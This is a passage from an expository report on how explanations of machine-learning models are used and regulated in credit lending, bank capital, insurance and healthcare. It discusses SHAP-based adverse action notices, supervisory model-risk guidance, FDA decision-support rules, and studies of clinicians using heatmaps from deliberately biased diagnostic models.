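A standard attribution chart might have missed the fault. If a model gives no weight to cerebral palsy, a faithful chart shows its contribution as zero, and a chart of only the largest contributions leaves it out. A beneficiary would need a list of all the model's inputs, including those that had no effect, to notice the problem.

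Houston's school district used private software to estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and considered these scores when deciding whom to dismiss. The vendor kept its formula secret even from the district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The judge pointed out that a mistake could come from data entry or from the code. The district settled and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while the scores remained unverifiable.

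A short explanation of the kind the CJEU described would have told a Houston teacher which data the software used and perhaps what would have raised the score. The teacher could then have corrected a wrong class list. But finding a fault in the code would have required recalculating the scores, using the formula and other teachers' data. The expert in CK's case wanted similar material for the same reason.

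### Reasons and correctness

A right to reasons does not include a right to proof that the decision was correct. If a lender rejects an applicant because it has mistaken another person's missed payments for theirs, it can meet its duty to give reasons by citing those payments, even though the decision is wrong. A lender that refuses to explain a rejection breaks the law, even if the applicant would certainly have defaulted.

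Other parts of the GDPR deal with correctness more directly. Organisations must keep personal data accurate and be able to show that they do. In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU added that a national law authorising automated decisions must require appropriate statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. A regulator would check compliance with these duties by examining data and test results from many cases, which a letter to one applicant cannot provide.

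An applicant refused a loan because of an estimated 40% risk of default never gets the chance to disprove the estimate by repaying. The applicant can challenge the refusal by showing that a fact was false, that the lender used a forbidden characteristic, or that it broke its own rules. A challenge is much harder if the applicant accepts the facts and disputes only the estimate, because the evidence for it is how other borrowers with similar records behaved.

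## Explanations in credit, banking and insurance

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, when most decisions came from a loan officer or a simple scorecard. The same duty now applies to a lender that uses a neural network. Financial supervisors also expect firms to understand their models, but some have begun to worry that demanding too much explanation would keep firms from using useful models.

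### The US refusal letter

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice. Regulation B, which implements the Act, lets the lender either state its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones, so the lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low or that the refusal followed internal policy. The duty also applies when a lender closes an existing account or worsens its terms.

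The Fair Credit Reporting Act imposes a separate duty when a decision draws on a credit report. A company that used a credit score must disclose the score and list the key factors that lowered it in order of importance, usually no more than four. The Act also covers landlords, employers and insurers, so an insurer that charges a driver more because of a credit report must notify the driver. A lender can't satisfy ECOA by repeating these factors, because they explain the credit score rather than the lender's own decision.

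The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers both laws, published two circulars about complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) affirmed that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed reasons that are vague or inaccurate. If a model rejected an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, it would probably have to name the type of shop or goods instead of citing "purchasing history".

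The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The withdrawal left the Act and Regulation B unchanged, because the circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements of their own. Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, had argued that the second circular created legal uncertainty. But parts of that circular only repeated Regulation B, under which a lender can't comply by ticking the nearest reason on a sample form if that reason is not the factor it used. The advice about naming the type of shop went further than the regulation, and a lender now has more room to dispute it.

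### How attributions become stated reasons

The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways of choosing reasons from a scorecard. In both, the lender names the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for a group. The group is either all applicants or only those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Lenders may also use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of either of these.

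In this invented example, the pass mark is 180:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average, all applicants | Average, just passed | Shortfall against all | Shortfall against just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Level of debt | 35 | 50 | 57 | 15 | 22 |
| Age of accounts | 20 | 45 | 38 | 25 | 18 |
| Recent applications | 45 | 50 | 37 | 5 | −8 |
| Total | 140 | 215 | 182 | 75 | 42 |

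The main reason for rejecting the applicant is payment history if they are compared with all applicants, but debt if they are compared with people who just passed. This is because many of the people who just passed also had poor payment histories and made up for them with low debt. The commentary allows the lender to give either reason in its letter.

For a scorecard that adds up points, these shortfalls are SHAP values with the sign reversed, if the software uses the same group as background data and breaks the correlations between features. Lenders who followed the commentary were therefore calculating a simple kind of Shapley value long before the SHAP library existed. A boosted-tree model has no separate score for each factor, so a lender needs something like SHAP to produce one. The meaning of "substantially similar" is then less clear, because the features interact and the lender has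 to choose how to divide the effect of the interaction among them.

The choice of comparison group also changes the explanation for the applicant with missed payments and high debt. Missed payments ranked first when SHAP compared the applicant with the ten people in the earlier background data. If the comparison group is instead people with missed payments but little debt, whose risk of 0.10 is just under the lender's cutoff of 0.12, SHAP gives high debt a value of 0.30 and missed payments a value of zero. The letter would then name only the debt, which is the problem the applicant has to fix to get the loan.

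A lender that uses SHAP for these notices has several steps to get right:

1. It checks that the model caused the refusal. If the lender automatically rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy, the notice must name the bankruptcy, whatever the SHAP values are.
2. It calculates attributions for the output that it compares with the cutoff, using one of the permitted comparison groups.
3. It sets aside features that helped the applicant, and adds together features that express the same reason.
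4. It ranks what remains and keeps the principal reasons. The commentary sets no fixed number but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender can't drop a principal reason because it would be awkward to disclose.
5. It turns each feature into words that are specific enough for the applicant to recognise what the lender used. If the lender considered only bank references, for example, Regulation B calls for "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references".

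The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor affected the decision. It can cite length of time at an address without saying whether or why the model counts a short stay against applicants. An applicant may therefore learn less from a lawful notice than from a SHAP chart, and much less than the EU rulings on credit scoring require.

### FinRegLab's tests of commercial tools

FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, and Stanford researchers studied whether the tools sold to lenders can support these notices. Their report, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), covers products from seven companies, including Zest AI, H2O.ai and Fiddler, along with open-source methods. The researchers tested the tools on models that predict credit card delinquency, ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees and neural networks. To check a tool's explanations, they changed the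 features it had identified and measured the effect on predicted risk. They also compared the explanations that different tools produced for the same applicants.

Some tools reliably found features that drove the predictions, in complex models as well as simple ones, which suggests that a complex model doesn't by itself prevent a lender from giving an accurate notice. But no tool was best at every task, and the tools did not always identify the same features, so a lender can't assume a tool will work on its own model because it worked on someone else's. The tests measured whether the reasons matched the model, so a tool could pass them even if the model misjudged the applicant.

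### What validators do with SHAP

A bank's validators use explanations to look for faults before a supervisor or a customer finds them. They might plot the SHAP values for debt against borrowers' actual debts and notice that the model appears to treat very large debts as safer than moderate ones. SHAP values alone can't establish this, so they would then rerun the model with different debts to see whether predicted risk falls. If it does, the cause might be a quirk of the data, such as the bank having lent large sums only to people with substantial savings.

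Validators can also compare the main drivers of a new model's predictions with those of a simpler model. If they differ, the developers need to explain why. After the bank starts using the model, a change in the drivers may show that its customers have changed or that a data feed has broken.

None of this completes a validation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed supervisors' rules on model risk management and found that all of them covered governance, documentation, validation and monitoring, while only a couple mentioned explainability by name. The idea is usually implicit. A validator can hardly judge whether a model's assumptions are sound, for example, without some understanding of how it works. The rules they reviewed in September 2025 differ most over models that a firm doesn't fully understand:

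| Guidance | Relevant expectation |
|---|---|
| US: Federal Reserve and Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), 2011 | Staff who use a model should be able to question its assumptions when the output makes no sense. For bought-in models, banks may rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. |
| Japan: Financial Services Agency, 2021 | Validation of a bought-in model may have to use the best information available. |
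| United Arab Emirates: central bank, 2022 | A bought-in model that the firm doesn't fully understand is not fit for purpose. |
| UK: SS1/23, 2023 | Users should understand a model's merits and limitations. A lack of explainability makes a model count as more complex. |
| Canada: E-23, 2023 draft | Validators should make sure that the relevant people can understand the model. |

A bank that licenses a credit model could probably satisfy the 2011 US guidance by changing the inputs and comparing the outputs with those of its own model. The same evidence might not be enough in the United Arab Emirates. The OCC's 2021 handbook for examiners is more explicit about AI than the 2011 guidance, and tells banks to decide whether a model is explainable enough for its intended use.

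The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate capital with their own models, but covers their other models too. Canada's supervisor completed E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect in May 2027 and applies to insurers as well as banks.

Most of these rules set stricter requirements for riskier models, and opacity tends to raise a model's risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this somewhat ironic, because explainability matters most for the models that lack it.

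### The FCA's examples

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has avoided writing rules specifically for AI, and firms have found it hard to tell how the existing rules apply. A parliamentary committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026. *AI in financial services* (2026), which the FCA released on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision of firms, its discussions with industry and its programmes for testing AI.

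According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the examples fall into three areas: the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience. Explainability is not a separate area, although the trade publication FOW (2026) reported in June that the regulator had discussed it with firms while preparing the examples. A bank therefore has to treat it as part of other duties. For instance, if customers can't understand why a bank turned them down, the bank may have trouble showing that it treats them well.

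Lawyers disagree about how much the publication helps. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that it does little to clarify what the regulator expects. Lawyers in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* warn of tougher supervision and enforcement after the regulator found failings at more than 200 firms. Both could be right, since the FCA can enforce a general duty without first defining a good explanation.

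### The case for accepting less explanation

In a paper for the BIS's Financial Stability Institute that expresses their own views, not the institute's, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that supervisors should sometimes accept a model that falls short of their standards for explanation. Deep neural networks may never meet a strict requirement to show how they arrived at an outcome. If such a model predicts losses much better than a simple one, banning it could leave a bank with a poorer understanding of its risks and deprive customers of better services.

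The exception they propose is narrow. The model must perform "unambiguously and significantly" better than simpler alternatives, and its shortfall in explainability must be limited. Supervisors would also consider how much harm the model could do. In return for the exception, a bank would have to provide other safeguards:

- frequent tests of whether the outputs stay consistent, some of them by outsiders
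- continuous monitoring of the outputs
- tighter control of data, and more human oversight
- automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions
- for high-impact uses, readiness to stop using the model as soon as a flaw appears.

The argument depends on the gain in performance, which a bank has to demonstrate. As a first step, supervisors could ask developers to compare a complex model with simpler challengers in a variety of scenarios. On the earlier benchmark results, it would often be hard to justify an exception for a boosted-tree model over an explainable boosting machine, because its advantage is small. The case for the newest tabular models would be stronger. But a benchmark can't establish how a model will perform in a recession unlike any in its data, when a mistaken approval would do the most harm.

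Supervisors would also find it difficult to decide whether a model's shortfall in explainability is limited, because there is no accepted measure of explainability and tests of faithfulness often disagree. Two supervisors could apply the same exception to the same model and reach different conclusions. The proposal is more convincing about safeguards, since a supervisor does not need to settle how explainable a model is to check that a bank can switch it off.

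Models that determine a bank's capital need stricter treatment, because a bank gains directly if its model understates risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models for only some kinds of exposure, or setting a tougher output floor. An output floor stops a bank's own models from reducing its measured risk below a set percentage of the figure produced by the supervisors' standard method. Basel III, the international standard for bank capital, sets the floor at 72.5%.

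A bank might have £100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard method but £55 billion under its own models. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, it would need £4.4 billion of capital based on its own models. The existing floor raises this to £5.8 billion, and a floor of 85% would raise it to £6.8 billion. The floor protects depositors from a badly wrong model even if nobody understands the error. But it doesn't protect an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses, and a high floor removes much of the bank's incentive to build a better model.

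Banks that use their own credit models to calculate capital requirements must produce estimates that are "plausible and intuitive". But a complex model may find a relationship that seems odd but predicts losses better. Supervisors who insist on intuitive results would reject this improvement, but if they accept unintuitive ones, they will sometimes approve a model that relies on a coincidence in the data.

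### Insurance

An insurer's model can harm customers by setting premiums too high or wrongly rejecting claims. It can also harm the insurer by underpricing risks without anyone noticing. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) addressed both problems in a 2025 paper on AI, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. The IAIS advises supervisors to require meaningful explanations, particularly where a system materially affects customers or an insurer's solvency. It considers explanations especially important for claims decisions and disputes.

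The IAIS gives insurers several ways to respond to an opaque model. They could use complex AI only to challenge and refine a traditional pricing model, which still sets the price. They could use a complex model if they also use tools such as SHAP or LIME and recognise the tools' limits. If the risks are high or the tools aren't good enough, they should consider a simpler model. When insurers can't reach the level of explanation they want, the IAIS recommends other controls and human oversight. A system that encounters unfamiliar conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person.

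The IAIS approach differs from the one in the Emirates, where more oversight can't make up for an insurer's or bank's poor understanding of a model it bought from a vendor. It is closer to the exception that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose, but puts more weight on switching to a simpler model.

Explanations can easily become uninformative. In one of its examples, the IAIS suggests telling a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on their premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. This doesn't tell the customer whether their driving history raised or lowered the premium. Suppose the customer pays £900 and the average customer pays £600. If SHAP attributes £120 of the difference to driving history, £90 to the vehicle, £60 to location and £30 to everything else, the percentages match the example. Giving the customer these amounts and the £600 average would be much more useful. A driver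 with no accidents who sees an extra £120 for driving history has good reason to ask the insurer to check its records.

### SHARC and regulatory capital

Supervisors review the models that banks use to calculate capital, so a convincing explanation could be valuable to a bank that wants to use machine learning. *SHARC* ("SHAP for Regulatory Capital"; Vadrevu, 2026) proposes SHAP for such explanations.

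The underlying model covers seven stock indices. For each one, a machine-learning method called Gaussian process regression predicts an expected return and a volatility on the last day of an imagined 252-day crisis. A formula then combines these 14 numbers into a stressed value-at-risk (SVaR), an estimate of the loss that the portfolio would exceed only 1% of the time under those conditions. KernelSHAP divides up the result:

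SVaR = φ₀ + Σᵢ (φμᵢ + φσᵢ)

Here φ₀ is the SVaR before the crisis, φμᵢ is the contribution of the expected return on index i, and φσᵢ is the contribution of its volatility. In a scenario of war in West Asia, the final SVaR was −2.2231%, and the largest contribution came from the expected return on the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large eurozone companies.

SHARC explains the wrong part of the calculation. SHAP starts with the 14 predictions and explains only the formula that combines them, not the opaque regression that produces them. If the regression badly underestimated the volatility of Hong Kong shares, the contributions would still add up exactly to the SVaR. Vadrevu presents this exact sum as evidence that supervisors can audit the model, but exact SHAP values always add up this way, even for a bad model.

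The results also fit the paper's own checks less well than Vadrevu suggests. The indices that fall most are supposed to contribute most. In the war scenario, Hong Kong's Hang Seng index fell by 45% and the EURO STOXX 50 by 40%, but the EURO STOXX 50 contributed most. The portfolio's holdings might explain this, but it is harder to explain why the UK and Japanese indices, which fell by 30%, are counted as reducing the loss. For a portfolio that owns shares, a 30% fall should make the loss worse than it was before the crisis, so the software may have used a different comparison from the one in the formula.

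Vadrevu recommends that managers sell holdings and rely less on volatility hedges when expected returns account for more than 80% of the SVaR. A 40% fall spread evenly over 252 trading days is about 0.2% a day, which is less than a tenth of the SVaR if the SVaR is a one-day loss. Expected returns could still account for most of the change in the SVaR since before the crisis, which is what SHAP measures. A manager who thought expected returns accounted for most of the loss itself might give up hedges that the portfolio needs.

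Vadrevu also misunderstands consistency, one of the properties that Lundberg and Lee used to justify SHAP, taking it to mean that a larger shock can't make a smaller contribution. Consistency is about how contributions compare between two models, not between two inputs to the same model, so it doesn't guarantee this.

Vadrevu argues that the charts satisfy supervisors' requirements for documentation, but gives no example of a supervisor accepting them. Opacity does not completely rule out machine learning in this area. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used it to calculate capital for credit risk.

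### Evidence beyond explanations

Supervisors can test some models without explaining them. An ordinary value-at-risk model, for example, estimates a loss that a bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days, or two or three days in 250. Under the Basel rules, up to four such days in 250 is acceptable, while ten or more leads supervisors to presume that the model is faulty. The test works the same way for a simple formula and a neural network. It can't check a stressed figure like the one in SHARC, because the war in its scenario has not happened. For such figures, supervisors have to rely more on whether the scenario is reasonable and how the model responds when its inputs change.

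A bank can partly check a credit model by comparing predicted and actual defaults. If the model predicts about 200 defaults among 10,000 borrowers and 260 occur, the gap is too large to be a likely result of chance, provided that defaults are independent. The bank would then have good reason to think that the model underestimates risk. But defaults tend to rise together in a recession, so the extra defaults might reflect a bad year. A SHAP chart for each borrower would not reveal that the model had predicted too few defaults, although it might later help the bank find the cause.

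International banking standards call for this kind of evidence as well as an understanding of the model. Models used to calculate capital requirements must have good predictive power and sound assumptions, and senior managers remain responsible for understanding the limits of the results. For a model bought from a vendor, benchmarking and sensitivity analysis may be the best evidence available. Generative AI is harder to test because some of its newer uses have no agreed right answers to compare with the output.

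A firm that has to justify its decisions to someone else needs an explanation even when test results are good. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, examined explainability more closely where firms had to account for decisions to clients, investors, employees or auditors. It looked at what drove an application's results and how the application behaved under different conditions, to judge whether the results were plausible and robust.

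## Explanations in healthcare

Doctors can often check a model's advice by examining the patient, ordering another test or sometimes seeing within days whether a treatment works. Loan officers have fewer ways to catch a wrong prediction, so hospitals depend less than lenders on explanations to judge a model.

### What medical AI products show clinicians

By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 78% of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). Many such products provide no explanation of their output. Of 104 products for interpreting medical images that the FDA cleared between January 2016 and October 2023, 59% were triage tools, which flag a suspicious scan so that a radiologist looks at it sooner but don't mark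 where the problem is.

The products that offered an explanation usually showed where the finding was, for example with a heatmap or a box around a suspected tumour. Five products described the finding in words (for example, "round"), five gave measurements, and one displayed similar past cases. None gave a counterfactual. The mix of explanations may have changed since 2023 because the FDA has authorised many more devices.

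Researchers don't do much more with explanations than manufacturers do. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a review from April 2026, examined 20 studies of imaging AI used at the patient's side. Fifteen didn't mention explainability, three used methods such as Grad-CAM only during development, and two showed explanations to clinicians. None of the 20 tested whether clinicians understood the explanations or decided differently because of them. *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics* (Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues, 2025) selected 43 papers that used explanation methods, and only 44% of those proposed any validation centred on human users.

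Hospitals also use predictive tools inside their electronic health records, such as alerts for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to Nong and colleagues (2025), about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023, mostly from the company that supplied their records software. Federal rules for these tools have required facts about the model rather than reasons for each prediction.

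### When a clinician can review the basis

US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
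3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Under the first condition, a program that analyzes X-rays is a device no matter how well it explains its results. Software that advises patients directly also remains a device.

The fourth condition comes close to legally rewarding explainability, but the FDA mostly recommends documentation. The developer should state whom the software is for, which inputs it needs, how the algorithm works in general, how it performed in validation and what data it relies on. The software should show the relevant facts about each patient and flag any that are missing or unexpected. The FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the logic applied to the patient. It doesn't name SHAP or any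 other explanation method, and it makes no exception for complex or proprietary software.

One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatments for kidney failure by matching a patient's record to practice guidelines. It shows which criteria the patient meets, so a doctor can check each one against the guideline. A boosted-tree model with 200 inputs could come with a SHAP chart, but a doctor would have no comparable way to check whether the model had weighed the inputs sensibly. It is unclear whether such a chart would satisfy the FDA. The agency suggests that some developers test their design with users.

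Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and a few other facts, unless the program predicts an event within 24 hours. It cites automation bias, which increases when people are short of time. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency already took this approach in 2022 and still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical.

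In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding transparency principles for medical devices. Under these principles, manufacturers should clearly communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and limits, and its logic when available. A manufacturer can therefore follow them even if nobody can describe the model's logic, as long as it is open about how well the model works and for whom.

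### The end of the federal model card

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software. Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) outlines them: who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plans for monitoring it. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared this "model card" to a nutrition label.

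The requirement is about to end. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule known as HTI-5, aims to reduce the burden on software developers. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's auditor. ONC dropped 14 of its 60 certification criteria, rather than the 34 it had proposed, but kept its plan to abolish the model card. Developers will also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

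ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, not doctors at the bedside. Nonalgorithmic adds that many tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's device review, which leaves only the discrimination rule to cover them.

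None of the 31 facts explains an individual prediction, so doctors who want to know why an alert went off lose nothing from the change. But a hospital that treats mostly elderly patients could use the card to find out whether the developer had tested the tool on elderly people. From January it will have to ask for that information in its contract, and a small hospital may have little power to get it.

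### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another method, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

The data correctly showed that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was because hospitals knew pneumonia was dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that used the model to send them home would have denied them that treatment. The researchers concluded that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and they couldn't tell what else it had learned, so they chose a simpler and less accurate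 model.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They trained an additive model of the kind explainable boosting machines use on data from 14,199 patients. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest, and one of its terms showed the asthma effect. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons. A doctor could edit such a term to correct it. Deleting the asthma column before training would be less reliable, because the model could pick up the same pattern from a related feature, such as an inhaler prescription.

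An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this fault. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so those with asthma did tend to survive, and a model scored better for predicting this. Somebody with medical knowledge had to look at what the model had learned, and they did so by examining a readable model, not a post-hoc explanation of a black box.

### COVID-19 and the corners of X-rays

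Post-hoc methods did help to expose the second fault. Early in the pandemic, many research teams trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took images of infected patients from one source and images of everyone else from another, so a network could score well by learning to recognise the source.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks were almost perfect on held-out images from the same sources and much worse on images from other hospitals. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right. A second method, which redrew an X-ray so that the network would change its answer, altered some of the same irrelevant features. The researchers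 then edited the images directly, for instance by swapping the markers, and confirmed that this changed the networks' output.

Testing at other hospitals had already revealed a problem, and the maps helped to identify it. DeGrave and colleagues warn that outside tests can miss a shortcut if it works just as well in the new hospital. For example, if every hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a network that recognises portable X-rays will look accurate everywhere, but it will be of little use to a doctor, who already knows which patients are in bed.

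### How well saliency maps find disease

The maps were useful to DeGrave and colleagues because they highlighted areas away from the disease. A radiologist who sees a heatmap over a lung is more likely to assume that it marks the disease. Saporta and colleagues tested this assumption in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). They compared maps from seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same images to provide a human benchmark.

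One score was the overlap between the outlined area A and the highlighted area B:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap score is 1 if the highlighted and outlined areas match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. A second score counted how often the most strongly highlighted point fell inside the outline. Suppose an abnormality covers 100 pixels and the map highlights 400, including all of those 100. The overlap score is only 0.25, but the map still counts as a hit on the second score if its strongest point is inside the outline.

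Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but all of them did significantly worse than the human benchmark. Grad-CAM was furthest below the benchmark on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, partly because its grid is too coarse to outline a small nodule. It also located abnormalities less accurately when the network was less confident, which is when a radiologist might most want help.

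These scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. If a network diagnoses COVID-19 from a corner marker, a faithful map will highlight the marker and score zero. In *Evaluating Explainability*, four FDA researchers (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) propose judging the explanations in imaging devices separately on consistency, plausibility, fidelity to the model and usefulness for the task. A low overlap score could mean that the map misrepresents the network or that the network relies on the wrong part of the image. A hospital needs to know which, because a better map would solve only the first problem.

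### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read up to nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For every patient, participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

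Two of the nine cases came without AI and gave a baseline. Six came with a model's estimates for the three diseases. The researchers used a standard model for three of those six and deliberately biased models for the other three. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, another rated heart failure as likely in patients with a high body mass index, and the third rated COPD as likely when the X-ray was blurred. In the remaining case, the participants read advice from an imaginary trusted colleague.

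The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the model's estimates and 231 to see the estimates alone. When a model was biased, its heatmap tended to highlight parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, so an attentive reader might notice the bias. Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time.

| AI advice | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
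|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model, with heatmap | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased models reduced accuracy much more than the standard model improved it, and the heatmaps did not reliably prevent this harm. With a biased model, participants who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be a small harm or a worthwhile benefit. Advice from the imaginary colleague raised accuracy by about 8 points, so good advice could have helped more than the standard model did.

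On these averages, a hospital would lose accuracy by using AI without explanations if more than about 20% of the AI's predictions were biased in this way. With heatmaps, the threshold would be about 33%. The difference is too uncertain to base plans on, but both figures suggest that reducing biased predictions matters more than explaining them.

The participants in the experiment were not radiologists and couldn't examine patients or order another test, and the only explanations they saw were heatmaps. About two-thirds of the participants didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased, so training might have made them more alert. Still, the experiment is the best direct test in medicine of premise 4, that an explanation would probably reveal a wrong decision. Most of the harm remained even though the explanations contained the evidence of the error.

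### Trials since then

Heatmaps may be a poor kind of explanation. *Care to Explain?* (2024) compared two kinds in an experiment with 220 physicians, most of them radiologists. Some saw the AI highlight a region of a chest X-ray, and others saw similar images from past cases. When the AI was right, physicians who saw the highlighted region were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw past cases. When the AI was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. Every physician saw an explanation, so the study can't show whether they would have done better without one.

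A more encouraging result came from dermatology, where Chanda and colleagues built a system that explains a melanoma diagnosis in dermatologists' own terms, by naming a suspicious characteristic and marking where it appears. In 2024 they found that these explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and trust but not their accuracy, much as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found with fraud reviewers. In 2025 they tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images while tracking their eye movements, and accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with the same kind of AI advice alone. The sample of images was small, but the gain was statistically significant.

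Averages can also hide large differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days with a model's prediction, and 14.3 days when similar images were added to explain the prediction. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and some of the sonographers did worse with explanations than without. A hospital that switched explanations on for everyone might help some staff and hinder others, and it couldn't tell which without comparing their performance with and without explanations.

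These experiments used stored images or written cases. None followed patients to see whether an explanation changed what happened to them.

### The "false hope" argument

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanations can't do what people want from them in patient care. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia and a heatmap highlights part of the lung. The heatmap doesn't show whether the model responded to fluid in the lung, the outline of the heart or a quirk of the image. The clinician has to decide what the highlighted area means, and people tend to assume that the model relied on what they would have looked for themselves.

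The second step of the argument resembles Durán and Jongsma's objection that the explainer needs testing too. A clinician who doubts a prediction then has two uncertain outputs to assess instead of one. A sensible-looking explanation may also make the clinician less careful. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that thorough validation in varied groups of patients is a more direct way to establish that a model is safe. They still recommend explanations to developers and auditors, who can look for patterns across many cases.

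One reply is ethical. Amann and colleagues had already argued in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020) that leaving explainability out of decision-support systems threatens core values of medicine, including patients' ability to make informed choices. A patient deciding on surgery may reasonably want to know what a risk score is based on. But an unfaithful explanation would not make the choice better informed, so this reply works only if explanations are reliable, which Ghassemi and colleagues doubt.

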